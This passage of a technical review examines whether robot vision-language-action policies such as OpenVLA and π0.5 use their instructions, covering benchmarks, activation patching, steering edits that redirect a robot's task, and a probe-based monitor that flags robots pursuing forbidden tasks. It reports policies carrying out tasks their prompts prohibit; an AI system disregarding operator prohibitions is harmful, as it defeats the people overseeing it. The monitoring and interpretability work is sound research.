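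In three LIBERO suites, each scene goes with a single task. The vision-only policy succeeded in 90.2% of runs in Spatial, compared with 97.8% for the full policy, 99.6% in Object, compared with 98.8%, and 86.0% in Long, compared with 92.0%. In LIBERO-Goal, which has ten tasks, the vision-only policy fell to 9.8% while the full policy scored 97.4%. A policy that picked one of the ten tasks at random and carried it out as well as the full policy would succeed about 9.7% of the time, so the vision-only policy had probably learned the movements and lacked only a way to tell which task to do.

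A high score on the first three suites is therefore no evidence that a policy follows instructions. The LIBERO-Goal result shows that imitation does teach a policy to use the instruction when the data requires it.

Larger and more varied datasets reduce the problem but may not remove it. On two collections of real robot recordings, BridgeData V2 and Fractal, the vision-only policy reached a training loss of 0.13 and the full policy 0.08. Lian and colleagues call these comparable, but the first is about 60% higher, so the instructions did help predict actions in that data. The vision-only policy succeeded almost 0% of the time in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the recordings, so whatever links it had learned between images and tasks did not carry over.

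### Moved objects and changed tasks

The standard LIBERO test uses the same tasks, objects and instructions as the training data, with only slight changes to where objects start. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) extended it in *LIBERO-PRO* with larger changes, which can alter an object's colour or size, move objects, rephrase the instruction, change the background or set a different task. They tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, which all succeed more than 90% of the time on the original tasks.

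Moving objects and changing the task reduced success the most. With objects moved in LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of runs, and OpenVLA and π0 in none. When the team gradually moved the target, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 simulator distance units, and π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4.

Some of their runs look like pure replay. A policy told to pick up the salad dressing grasped a tin of soup that stood in its place. With the bottle removed, it closed its gripper on empty air where the bottle usually stood. It also fetched the salad dressing when the instruction was "xxx" or a string of random letters. Zhou and colleagues conclude that policies recall memorised movements and barely use language. The first two examples don't separate these claims, because the policy may have used either the look of the scene or the words "salad dressing" to select the usual location. Only the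 runs with meaningless instructions rule out the words.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) later ran six policies on the same benchmark in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs numbers instead of tokens, π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs tokens, and TurboVLA is another VLA. The table gives success rates in per cent. The last two columns are averages over the Object, Goal and Spatial suites. The figures for the original tasks cover all four suites and, except for π0.5, come from each policy's developers.

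| Policy | Original tasks | Objects moved | Different task requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| SmolVLA | 87.3 | 0.0 | 5.9 |
| TurboVLA | 97.7 | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 11.2 | 27.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 24.7 |
| π0.5 | 96.7 | 31.7 | 29.6 |

All six policies lose most of their success under both changes. The three π models handle a different request in a familiar scene better than the others, which suggests that the instruction influences them more. This can't be confirmed from success rates alone, because a robot that goes to the right object and then drops it still counts as failing.

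### Empty, wrong and negated prompts

Grant and colleagues measured how often five VLAs succeeded with an empty prompt. The next table gives these success rates in per cent, each followed in brackets by the rate with the correct prompt. A dash means they report no result for that combination.

| Policy | Goal | Object | Spatial | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 5.8 (92.6) | 31.6 (91.0) | 55.0 (91.0) | 56.6 (86.4) |
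| OpenVLA-OFT | 12.0 (98.0) | 96.0 (100.0) | 58.0 (92.0) | – |
| X-VLA | 10.0 (94.0) | 60.0 (100.0) | 48.0 (98.0) | 28.0 (87.6) |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.0 (97.0) | 70.0 (93.0) | – | 67.0 (83.0) |
| SmolVLA | – | 0.0 (89.2) | – | – |

Each figure for π0.5 comes from 500 runs, 50 for each of ten tasks. All 50 runs of a task began from the same arrangement of objects, so the 500 runs cover at most ten starting arrangements.

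Every policy tested on LIBERO-Goal did worst there, as the missing-information argument predicts. Grant and colleagues conclude that language matters only when the scene leaves the task open. The results in the Object column do not fit this conclusion well. Lian and colleagues' vision-only policy scored 99.6% in that suite, so the images contain enough information. Yet without a prompt, π0.5 lost about two thirds of its success and SmolVLA failed in all 500 runs. Another version of SmolVLA, trained on the MetaWorld benchmark, hardly needed the prompt, succeeding in 82% of easy tasks without one and 85% with one. The same design can therefore learn to use a redundant instruction or ignore it, depending on its training.

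The policies also never received an empty prompt in training, so it may disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to the missing information. A normal instruction for the wrong task avoids this problem. When Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 another task's instruction, its success at the original task fell from 91.5% to 0% in LIBERO-Goal, but only from 100% to 64.7% in the Spatial suite, where they had just 34 runs. GR00T N1.5 still completed the original task in half of its Object suite runs when the prompt named the wrong object, but in none of its LIBERO-Goal runs.

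Grant and colleagues also put "do not" in front of the usual instruction. π0.5 still completed the task in 29 of 30 runs, compared with 26 of 30 with the normal instruction. They take this as evidence that π0.5 does not follow the meaning of instructions. The result does show that the policy has not learned what "not" means for its actions, which is unsurprising if demonstrations only show people doing what the label describes. But a policy that picks its target by the object's name would behave the same way, so the result does not show that π0.5 ignores the prompt.

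In another test, they varied the object named in the prompt, kept the scene fixed and compared where π0.5's gripper ended up. They found no significant difference in any of three suites and concluded that the name does not determine where the arm goes. But every task in the Object suite ends with an object going into the basket, so the gripper's final position reveals little about which object it went to first.

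A linear probe on the late layers of each policy distinguished the kinds of prompt with over 99% accuracy, so this information at least reaches those layers.

### Copying one task's activations into another

Grant and colleagues tested what the action expert represents by patching its activations for whole runs. They ran π0.5 on one task, the source, and saved the activations at two layers of the action expert at every step. They then ran it on a different task, the destination, and overwrote the activations at those layers with the saved ones each time the policy computed an action. The cameras showed the destination scene throughout this second run.

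Grant and colleagues argue that the arm should reach for a cup in the new scene if the expert represented something like "pick up the cup", but repeat the source movement if it represented a movement to a fixed place. Over 1,968 runs, π0.5 completed the destination task only 2.6% of the time, and its behaviour followed the source task in 99.6% of cases. They conclude that the policy has learned coordinate-bound motor programs, meaning movements tied to absolute positions in the workspace.

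The 99.6% figure is based on the direction of movement at each step. The team checked whether the patched policy's action was closer in direction to the source action or the destination action, and left out near ties. This measure is weak evidence of whether the whole path matches. When the team compared the shapes of the paths in 338 runs, 87% were closer to the source. In one test, they shuffled the recorded steps, and the measure still classed 87% of runs as following the source.

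The corresponding figures were 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to its architecture, in which the layers of the action expert alternate between reading the vision-language model and processing the actions. But they also replaced less of the signal in SmolVLA, patching only the feed-forward block's contribution to a layer rather than the layer's entire output, as they did in π0.5. The live scene could therefore still influence SmolVLA's actions, so its figure does not measure the same thing as π0.5's.

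They repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, after training π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. Without patching, the policy succeeded in 160 of 210 runs. They tested patching on two tasks, stacking a grey block on a blue one and putting a soft toy in a bowl. With the stacking activations patched in and a prompt to move the toy, the arm stacked the blocks in 26 of 26 runs. With the toy activations patched in and a prompt to stack the blocks, it moved the toy in 18 of 26 runs, and in the other eight it reached for the toy but failed to grip it. Without patching, the arm never did the task it had not been prompted to do in 49 runs. With random activations of the same size patched in, it did so once in 48.

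In a further 50 runs, they moved the recorded task's object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. The patched arm went to the old position every time. If another block was there, it picked that up, and if nothing was there, it closed its gripper on nothing. When the two blocks had swapped places, it stacked them smoothly but in the wrong colour order.

### Why the patch forces a replay

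These results are weaker evidence than they seem that the policy moves to memorised coordinates, because the patch covered the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's action expert (layers 16 and 17, counting from 0). After layer 17, the network only converts the activations into the velocity used in flow matching. Once the recording has replaced that layer's output at every action position, nothing in the current image or instruction can affect the velocity.

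The recorded run and the patched run therefore use the same ten velocities $v_k$ and differ only in their starting noise $\omega$, so their actions are

$$a_{\text{source}} = \omega_{\text{source}} + 0.1\sum_{k=1}^{10} v_k, \qquad a_{\text{patched}} = \omega_{\text{new}} + 0.1\sum_{k=1}^{10} v_k = a_{\text{source}} + (\omega_{\text{new}} - \omega_{\text{source}})$$

If the experimenter also reuses the recorded noise, the last bracket is zero and the patched policy outputs exactly the recorded commands. Grant and colleagues give this equation in an appendix and confirm it in simulation. They reused the noise on the UR10e because the arm behaved poorly otherwise. They did not reuse it in the main simulation runs, so those actions were the recorded ones plus a random offset.

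The patched arm was therefore playing back a recording, and it would have gone to the old position however the policy had originally found the object. If the team had replayed commands from a person steering the arm by remote control, the arm would also have closed on empty air, but nobody would conclude that the person navigates by memorised coordinates.

Most of the control experiments have the same limitation, because a replay of the recorded commands would give the same results. Random activations failed to produce the source task, as expected, since they do not contain those commands. With a tenth of the training data, all 54 patched runs still followed the source, but a replay would not depend on the amount of training data. The test with partial patches is a little more informative, because the live scene keeps some influence. When the team mixed equal parts of live and recorded activations,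 34 of 35 runs followed the source. When the recorded share was a quarter, only 4 did. But the mixture enters just before the output, where it mostly blends one movement with another.

Results from the unpatched policy are better evidence, and they support the opposite conclusion. With the source prompt and no patch, π0.5 reached the displaced object on the UR10e. Grant and colleagues infer that the fixation on coordinates comes from the injected program. A simpler explanation is that it comes from the recording, and that the policy normally uses its cameras to correct for a shift of 10 to 15 cm.

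Some evidence of rigid behaviour does not depend on patching. In one task of the Long suite, π0.5 failed in all 25 runs from one set of starting arrangements but succeeded in 23 of 25 and 20 of 25 from neighbouring sets. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) made familiar objects heavier and signalled the change in the prompt or the image. Most of the six policies tested lifted the objects as before and succeeded less often. Together with the LIBERO-PRO results, this shows that VLAs adapt poorly to some changes, but not that they navigate by fixed coordinates.

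Intervening earlier in the network is more revealing because the later layers can still respond to the scene. In another experiment, Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction in LIBERO-Goal with filler words of the same length, which cut success from 139 of 150 runs to 12. Restoring the true instruction's activations at its positions in the vision-language part of the network brought success back to 137. Adding just one direction to layer 2 at all those positions gave 113 successes, compared with 6 for a random direction of the same size and 2 for the edit for a different task.

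This is good evidence that π0.5 uses its instruction to select the task, at least when the scene allows several. Similar edits worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5 but not in OpenVLA-OFT. The experiment does not show what π0.5 does when the instruction and the scene suggest different tasks, because the activations came from runs in the same scene and the edit stood in for a missing instruction rather than contradicting one already given.

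### Instructions that recall a place

Zhang and colleagues tested that competition directly on five LIBERO-Object tasks. They recorded where the gripper first closed, which shows where the policy sent the gripper even if the task later failed.

The first change swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Suppose the soup was always on the left in training and the butter on the right. If the prompt asks for soup after the swap and the arm still goes left, the policy may have recognised the scene and repeated its usual task, or it may have linked the word "soup" to the left-hand position. The second change distinguishes these explanations by keeping the original scene and requesting a different object in it. A policy that follows the scene will go to the original target's position. A policy that links names to positions will go where the newly requested object stood in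 the training scene where it was the target. A policy that finds the object in the image will go to its current position.

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA followed the scene, and the new instruction barely changed where they went. π0, π0-FAST and, in most runs, π0.5 went to the place where the requested object had been in training. Zhang and colleagues call the first pattern a scene shortcut and the second an instruction shortcut.

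π0.5 uses the instruction, but the words often lead it to a memorized place instead of the object in front of its cameras. This also fits the result of the "do not" test, since a negated instruction still names the object.

π0.5 did not always go to the remembered place. When the researchers swapped two objects, it reached the requested one in 42 of 200 runs, while the other five policies almost never did. To find out why, they looked at attention, the weights that set how much each token draws on every other token. When they moved a wine bottle, attention from the word for the bottle to the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30% in π0.5. In π0 and π0-FAST, it did not follow the bottle. The difference was already present before any of the three had trained on LIBERO.

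Attention shows where information could flow, but not whether it affects the action, so Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes through the network separately. On the first route, the image tokens attend to the instruction and the action tokens then attend to the image tokens, which lets the object's location in the image guide the arm. On the second, the action tokens attend to the instruction directly. Blocking either route leaves the prompt and the images unchanged.

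The count for this test leaves out runs in which the object's new position was also a remembered place from another task, which lowers the baseline from 42 to 29 of 200. π0.5 reached the moved object in none of the 200 runs when the route through the image was blocked, and in 64 when the direct route was blocked. So information about the object's current location was already guiding the arm, but the direct route often sent it to the old place instead.

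Blocking the direct route in every layer is unlikely to have damaged the network in other ways, since π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs when the scene was unchanged. The unchanged scenes also show why training leaves the shortcut in place. When the object is in its usual position, both routes lead to the same spot, so the loss doesn't favor either one. This is the missing-information argument applied to two ways of using the same instruction. With the direct route blocked, the arm still missed the moved object in 136 of 200 runs, so the shortcut is only part of the explanation.

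How far an object has moved also affects whether the policy reaches it. In a separate test on LIBERO-Goal, the researchers moved three objects to new positions and left the old ones empty. π0.5 reached the object in every run when the shift was less than 20 cm, in 55% of runs between 20 and 30 cm, and in 24% beyond that. For π0, the figures were 42.5%, 0% and 0%. If π0.5's movements were strictly tied to coordinates, it should have failed at a shift of 15 cm. Its perfect score below 20 cm is consistent with the unpatched policy's behaviour on the UR10e. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the instruction sends the arm towards a familiar place and that nearby visual feedback then corrects the final approach. They support this with attention data showing that the action tokens attend less to the requested object the further it is from the gripper.

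These experiments used simulated tasks, and the results with blocked routes come from only five of them. In these simulations, OpenVLA-OFT largely takes its task from the scene. When the scene and instruction conflict, π0.5 takes the object from the instruction, and where it then moves depends on a mixture of memory and vision.

### Remedies for ignored instructions

One remedy is to change the data so that the image no longer predicts the instruction. Lian and colleagues recommend recording several tasks in each scene, as in LIBERO-Goal. CAST, by Glossop and colleagues, adds counterfactual instruction labels to existing recordings, so that a scene has more than one instruction. In terms of the bound, both raise $H(g \mid o)$ above zero, so policies that use the instruction can achieve a lower loss than policies that ignore it.

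Recording new data is expensive, so Lian and colleagues also changed the training objective. Their method, LangForce, starts from Bayes' rule:

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid o, g)}{p(a \mid o)} = \log p(g \mid o, a) - \log p(g \mid o)$$

The left side measures how much more likely an action becomes once the instruction is known, and the right side measures how much easier the instruction is to guess once the action is known. Both are zero for a policy that ignores its instruction, so training that raises this quantity should discourage the policy from ignoring it.

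To estimate these terms, LangForce adds 64 trainable tokens that collect information for the action module. Each token in the language model can draw only on what comes before it, so the added tokens contain information from the image alone if they are placed before the instruction, and from both the image and the instruction if they are placed after it. The model is trained to predict the demonstrated action from each version, with an added term that makes the instruction easier to predict. When the robot runs, it uses only the version with the instruction.

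In SimplerEnv, LangForce raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5%. Adding the extra tokens without the new objective gave 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the objective. On a real arm trained to pick up four kinds of vegetable in the same scene, success rose from 71 of 120 runs to 97 of 120. The real-arm result is more relevant because the robot needs the instruction to pick the right vegetable, whereas SimplerEnv mainly tests whether a policy works in scenes that look different.

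It is less clear that LangForce works for the reason given. The added term uses the version of the extra tokens that comes before the instruction. These depend only on the image, so in theory they cannot add anything about the instruction that the image doesn't already contain. The gain may partly come from the model continuing to practise text prediction. The policy trained with LangForce could still answer an ordinary question, while the one trained without it produced gibberish.

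Zhang and colleagues' remedy needs no further training. At each step of flow matching, their method, Pathway-Separated Guidance, computes the velocity $v$ three times, once normally and once with each route restricted. The change from restricting the route through the image is $v_g$, and the change from blocking the direct route is $v_d$. The method then uses

$$\tilde v = v + 5\,v_g - v_d$$

which strengthens the first effect and removes the second. With objects moved in the LIBERO-Object suite, π0.5's success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. Across the three suites it rose from 31.7% to 44.7%, while success on the original tasks slipped from 96.7% to 95.2%. When the prompt asked for a different task, the gain was smaller, from 29.6% to 34.3%. The team chose the factor of 5 on 11 tasks with starting positions that also appear in the evaluation, which may flatter the results slightly.

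A cruder method strengthens the effect of the whole instruction by comparing the policy's output with and without it. When Zhang and colleagues tested one such method, CAG, success with moved objects fell slightly, to 29.6%. CAG also strengthened the shortcut. Asked for the alphabet soup, π0.5 reached it in 5 of 50 runs with CAG, down from 21 without it, and mostly closed its gripper on the butter that now stood in the soup's old place.

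Pathway-Separated Guidance can amplify only what the policy already extracts from the image. For the barbecue sauce, π0.5's attention showed little preference for the right object, and the method did not help. For targets more than 30 cm from their usual place, it raised the share of runs that reached the object from 24% to 50%. Replacing $v_g$ with a push towards the object's true position raised the share to 81%, so even at that distance the policy could often make the movement when guided in the right direction.

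## Where OpenVLA represents the task it was told to do

In LIBERO-Goal only the instruction determines the task, so a policy that does well there has to carry the content of the instruction through the network to its motor commands. Srivastava and Aqlan traced that path in a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on the suite's ten tasks, then edited the activations at different points along it to find which edits make the robot do a different task.

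### Labelling what the robot did

A success rate shows only whether the robot did the instructed task. LIBERO-Goal also makes it possible to measure which task the robot completed, because its ten tasks share a scene, so the robot could complete any of them in any rollout, and the simulator has a formal test for each, such as whether the bowl is on the stove. Srivastava and Aqlan ran all ten tests at every step of every rollout. They labelled each rollout with the first task whose test passed and kept passing for five steps, or until the rollout ended. If no test passed, they counted the rollout as a stall.

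The labels distinguish rollouts in which the robot completes no task from those in which it completes the wrong one. In 352 rollouts with ordinary instructions seen in training, OpenVLA completed the named task 78% of the time, close to the 79.2% its developers published. All 79 failures were stalls, and the policy never completed one of the other nine tasks instead.

### Prohibitions and changes of instruction

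An instruction such as "do not put the bowl on the stove" forbids one task and allows the robot to do any other, or nothing. Srivastava and Aqlan ran 120 rollouts with such prohibitions. OpenVLA carried out the forbidden task in 95 of them (79%) and stalled in the other 25.

OpenVLA stalled about as often with ordinary instructions as with prohibitions, so the stalls aren't good evidence of obedience. For 92 of the prohibitions, there was also a run with the plain instruction and the same starting arrangement. The robot completed the task in 76 of the negated runs and 81 of the plain ones. That difference of 5 percentage points could easily be chance, although the data don't exclude a real reduction of up to 14 points. Phrasing may matter a little. The robot did the forbidden task in 27 of 30 runs with "not" and 27 of 30 with "do not", but in 12 of 20 with "don't" and 13 of 20 with "never".

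π0.5 ignored "do not" in the same way in the smaller test by Grant and colleagues. OpenVLA had no examples to learn from, since none of the ten instructions in its fine-tuning data contains a negation. The test also covered only bans on whole tasks. It leaves open how OpenVLA would respond to a restriction on how to do a task, such as keeping the arm away from a particular object.

In another 285 rollouts, the researchers replaced the instruction partway through with one for a different task involving the same object. OpenVLA followed the new instruction in 35% of these runs. It stalled in 163 runs and completed some other task in 23, usually or always a familiar one from the same ten. Compliance depended heavily on which two tasks were involved, ranging from 0 of 24 runs to 24 of 24, and dropped when the change came later. That drop fits the earlier point that the instruction does less to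 lower the training loss as a run goes on.

### From the instruction to the last prompt token

OpenVLA's prompt is a fixed question about what action the robot should take, with the instruction inserted. At each of its 32 layers, the language model computes a separate list of activations for every prompt token. It produces the first number of the motor command at the last prompt token. Any information from the instruction that affects that number must therefore move from the instruction tokens to the last token somewhere in those layers.

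To find that point, Srivastava and Aqlan patched activations on 159 camera frames, one layer and one group of tokens at a time, using pairs of equal-length instructions. The table gives the median score for the first action token, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the same effect as switching instructions). A dash marks a value they do not state.

| Tokens patched | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 onward |
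|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tokens that differ | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Last prompt token | 0.04 | – | 0.77 |

At layer 8, the instruction's effect on the first action still comes almost entirely from the instruction tokens. Between layers 12 and 16, attention moves most of the information that matters for that action to the last prompt token. Changing the instruction tokens after layer 16 therefore makes little difference to the first action.

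The researchers also applied their linear probe for the executed task to the last prompt token. On frames from a given task, switching to another task's instruction cut the probe's probability for the original task to at most 0.05, so the probe's output depended on the instruction and not just the image. Putting "not" in front of the original instruction had no such effect. Up to layer 28, the probability of the named task stayed at 0.73 or higher with the plain instruction, with "please" added and with "not" added.

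The activations nevertheless contained information about the word "not". A second linear classifier distinguished it from neutral words of the same length with 100% accuracy at layer 4, 87% at layer 16 and 76% at layer 28, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenVLA therefore carries the word some way through the network without using it to suppress the task. The strongest evidence that the task isn't suppressed is the 95 rollouts in which the robot did what it was forbidden to do. The first classifier alone would be weak evidence, since it was trained only on runs without prohibitions.

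### Why an edit works at layer 8 and fails at layer 16

Patching on stored frames shows what affects a single action. To test whether an edit changes the task, Srivastava and Aqlan applied it at every step of a rollout. They ran 18 rollouts for most edits, covering three pairs of tasks in both directions from three starting arrangements.

Their most practical edit adds a fixed vector to each instruction token at layer 8. To compute the vectors, they took frames from other episodes, ran both instructions on each frame and averaged the difference in activations at each position. When the prompt named one task and the vectors pointed to the other, the robot did the other task in 12 of 18 rollouts. Copying in the exact activations for the current frame also succeeded in 12. If OpenVLA's success rate on these tasks matches its average, changing the prompt itself would have succeeded in about 14,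 so the fixed vectors worked nearly as well.

The same approach failed further up the network. For each dimension of the motor command, the researchers measured the transfer

$$\frac{a - a_c}{a_d - a_c}$$

where $a_c$ is the action under the original instruction $c$, $a_d$ is the action under the other instruction $d$, and $a$ is the action after the edit. If the arm would move 5 mm forward under $c$ and 3 mm backward under $d$, an edit that makes it move 2.6 mm backward has a transfer of 0.95. When they patched the last prompt token at layer 16, the transfer was 0.95 for the first dimension but at most 0.04 for the other five they measured.

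OpenVLA writes its commands one token at a time, which explains the gap. The last prompt token produces only the first number. For each later number, the network processes the action token it has just written, and that token can attend to the instruction again. Since the patch left the instruction tokens alone, the command that comes out is close to a mixture:

$$p(b_1 \mid o, d)\,\prod_{i=2}^{7} p(b_i \mid b_1, \dots, b_{i-1}, o, c)$$

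Suppose the stove task calls for a command beginning 160, 115, 51 and the plate task for one beginning 90, 180, 60 (both invented). After the patch, the command begins 90, 115, 51, so the arm moves forward or back as it would for the plate, but sideways and down as it would for the stove. In closed loop, this patch redirected none of 18 rollouts.

Patching all the text in the prompt at layer 16 also redirected none of 18. The patch now covers the instruction tokens, but it takes effect only after layer 16. In earlier layers, the later action tokens still attend to the original instruction, and by layer 16 they already contain most of the information they use from it. An edit at layer 8 is early enough to affect all seven numbers of the command.

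Srivastava and Aqlan also tried fixed vectors at layers 12 to 20 in 122 rollouts, varying the averaging method and strength. None redirected the robot, so the combined result for fixed vectors and prompt patches at these layers is 0 of 158. They also added some of these vectors to every action token, so attention to the unedited instruction cannot fully explain the failures. One version had a transfer of 0.47 to 1.00 in each dimension on stored frames but still failed in all 18 rollouts. Perhaps the activations at this depth already represent a movement suited to the current frame, which would make an average over many frames too crude, but the experiments don't settle this.

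The edit that did work after layer 16 used activations from the current frame. At every step, the researchers ran the policy with the other instruction on the same image and the same preceding action tokens, then copied its activations into the last prompt token and every action token. This redirected 7 of 18 rollouts at layer 16 and 15 of 18 at layer 24. When Grant and colleagues injected one task's activations into another in π0.5, the arm replayed a recording. That did not happen here, because the copied values came from the live scene. For controlling a robot, however, the method has no advantage over changing the prompt, since it requires running the policy with the other instruction.

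The exact success rates are uncertain because there were so few rollouts. A result of 0 out of 18 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 18%, and 12 out of 18 with a rate of 44% to 84%. The difference between layer 8 and the later layers is too large for this uncertainty to explain, at least for the three pairs of tasks tested.

### The path of the instruction in other policies

A separate experiment supports the explanation that OpenVLA's action tokens attend back to the prompt. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) prevented the action tokens from attending to the prompt text in all layers. OpenVLA's success rate, which had been between 58% and 75.5% across the LIBERO suites, fell to 0% in every suite. This shows that OpenVLA cannot complete its commands unless its action tokens can attend to the text. The experiment does not isolate the role of the instruction, because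 it blocked the whole text of the prompt, including the fixed question.

The same block barely affected π0.5 in LIBERO-Goal, where it succeeded in 96.5% of runs with the block and 96.0% without it. When Shi and colleagues instead stopped the image and text tokens from attending to each other, success fell to 11.5%. So in π0.5, most of the information that selects the task passes through the image tokens, the route Zhang and colleagues identified. The direct route mattered more in the Long suite, where blocking it cut success from 93.5% to 39.0%.

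If the instruction spreads into the image tokens early, an edit to the text tokens has to come early too. Grant and colleagues restored a missing instruction in π0.5 with a single direction, which worked at layers 2 and 5 of 18 after a pilot at layers 9 and 13 had failed. The layer-8 vectors in OpenVLA did something harder, overriding a task that was named in the prompt.

OpenVLA-OFT, a close relative of OpenVLA, behaves differently. It uses the same language model but lets all tokens attend to each other and outputs the whole action chunk at once. Grant and colleagues added the difference between the true instruction and filler text across its whole input, at layer 4 or layer 12. On eight tasks that the policy never completed with the filler alone, this produced 2 successes in 24 runs, compared with 24 successes with the true instruction. The layer numbers found in OpenVLA therefore can't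 be assumed to apply to other models.

Wulff and Cangelosi studied which changes to an instruction matter most to the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They sampled 10,000 steps from recorded demonstrations of the Long suite and altered the instructions in five ways. They replaced words with synonyms, with more general terms ("apple" with "fruit") or with the names of objects absent from the scene, reversed directions ("left" to "right"), or deleted the instruction. They then measured how much each layer contributed to the change in the flow-matching loss.

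Patching every layer separately takes a lot of computation, so they mainly used a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates the effect from a gradient:

$$\mathrm{AP}(\ell) \approx \big(a_\ell^{\text{clean}} - a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_{a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}} \mathcal{M}$$

Here $a_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ with the original or altered instruction, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the loss. The formula treats the rest of the network as linear. This worked well for GR00T N1.7, where the estimates correlated at 0.95 with the effects of actual patching. For π0.5 the correlation was only 0.09, so the estimates are little help in identifying which of its layers matter.

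Reversed directions had the largest estimated effects in the early layers of both models. For these changes in π0.5, actual patching gave an effect of the opposite sign in several layers, so the size of that estimate is doubtful. In a comparison that depends less on the shortcut, Wulff and Cangelosi measured how far each change altered the overall pattern of activations in π0.5. Only reversed directions and empty prompts made a visible difference. Naming an absent object had little effect in either model, although the researchers had expected a large one because the instruction is then impossible to carry out.

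These results show that the instruction influences the predicted movement, but not that the policies interpret it correctly. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so a policy that correctly reached for the right-hand plate after "left" became "right" would have scored worse, just like a policy whose predictions the edit had simply disrupted. They ran no rollouts. Shi and colleagues did run π0.5 and OpenVLA in the same suite with edited object names, and found mixed effects. Changing "moka pot" to "frypan", for example, cut success from 75% to 30%, while other substitutions had little effect.

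### Steering how the robot moves

Other edits change how the arm carries out the task but not the task itself. The labels from LIBERO-Goal may offer a simple way to distinguish these from edits that change the policy's goal. An edit has changed the goal if it causes a different task's test to pass, but has changed how the arm moves if the same test passes after a slower or higher movement.

Häon and colleagues worked on the second kind. The output of a feed-forward block is a sum of fixed vectors $w_i$, one for each neuron, weighted by how active the neuron is. To steer the policy, they chose a small set $S$ of neurons whose vectors favour words such as "slow" or "up", and held their activity at a constant $\alpha$:

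$$\mathrm{FFN}_{\text{steered}}(x) = \sum_{i \in S} \alpha\, w_i + \sum_{i \notin S} f_i(x)\, w_i$$

Besides the "fast" and "slow" comparison, an experiment on OpenVLA tested neurons associated with "up" at different depths. Holding those in the first half of the network fixed moved the gripper by an average of 0.007 along the measured axis. The average was 0.086 for neurons in the second half and 0.098 for neurons chosen from the whole network.

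The task edits in OpenVLA had the opposite pattern, with fixed vectors working at layer 8 but failing at later layers. One plausible reason is that changing how a robot moves can require only a constant adjustment. Making every command point slightly more upward, for example, takes the same change whatever the camera shows, so a fixed vector near the output is enough. A different task requires different movements from one frame to the next, and a fixed vector can produce those only if enough layers remain after it to combine the new goal with the scene. This explanation goes beyond what either team tested.

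Häon and colleagues also steered π0-FAST on a UR5, a real robot arm. For one task, they recorded 75 demonstrations of moving a toy penguin into a basket at low, medium or high clearance, all with the same instruction, so the policy learned several heights without any word for them. Across 10 rollouts per condition, boosting six "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and had more effect than adding "low" to the prompt. Boosting "high" neurons left the height close to normal.

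The same asymmetry appeared for speed in a task with a toy seal. Steering with "slow" neurons shortened the predicted movements, while steering with "fast" neurons made little difference. The robot executed only the unsteered commands while the software calculated what the steered policy would have done, so the result is evidence about individual predictions, not about a complete run at a slower speed.

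Steering how the robot acts can still interfere with its task. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a trade-off between the strength of a fixed edit and task success, which it reduces by adjusting the edit with feedback while the robot moves. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses linear controllers to steer π0.5 in simulation and on hardware while largely preserving its performance. According to Grant and colleagues, those controllers can change which object the robot chooses as well as how it grasps, so the same technique can edit either the robot's goal or how it carries out that goal.

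### Detecting that the robot is doing the wrong task

Knowing where a policy represents its task could also help an operator notice when the robot is pursuing the wrong one. Ordinary failure detectors are poorly suited to this, because a robot that smoothly carries out a forbidden task shows no sign of failing. Srivastava and Aqlan built a monitor that compares the read-out of their task probe with what the instruction allows:

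$$s_t = \max_{k \notin A} \log p(k \mid h_t) - \max_{k \in A} \log p(k \mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at the last prompt token, and $A$ is the set of allowed outcomes, including a stall if the instruction permits it. The score is positive when the most likely forbidden outcome is more probable than the most likely allowed one. The alarm goes off when the score stays above a threshold for ten steps in a row. The researchers set this threshold so that about 10% of normal, compliant rollouts would trigger the alarm.

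When the instruction prohibited a task, the monitor flagged all 95 rollouts in which the robot did that task, but also all 25 in which it stalled. The probe responds to the task that the instruction names, so after "not" its output is always the forbidden one. Flagging every prompt that contains "not" would work equally well. A detector based on the policy's uncertainty about its action flagged only 21% of the rollouts in which the robot did the forbidden task.

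Changing the instruction gave a more useful test because the robot only sometimes followed the new one. Within 60 steps of the change, a monitor using layer 32 flagged 88% of the rollouts that failed to follow the new instruction and 13% of those that followed it. Part of this separation is easy to achieve because some pairs of tasks almost always led to non-compliance, so rollouts were also compared within each task pair. Given one compliant and one non-compliant rollout from the same pair, the monitor scored the non-compliant one higher 88% of the time. A probe trained to predict success ranked them correctly 74% of the time, and action uncertainty did so 59% of the time.

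A probe with no access to OpenVLA's activations did almost as well, at 87%. It used the words of the current instruction and features of the camera image from DINOv2, a separate vision model. The difference was too small to distinguish from zero, so using the policy's activations brought no detectable benefit for this purpose. Srivastava and Aqlan recommend enforcing prohibitions outside the instruction and checking what the robot is doing against what its operator allowed. On this evidence, that check may need only a camera and the text of the instruction.

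## What policies trained by imitation encode about success

The task probe in OpenVLA can show which task the policy is pursuing, but not how well the attempt is going. Some robot systems train a value function to estimate that. A policy trained only by imitation has no value function, and its loss does not measure success, but researchers can still predict success from its activations.

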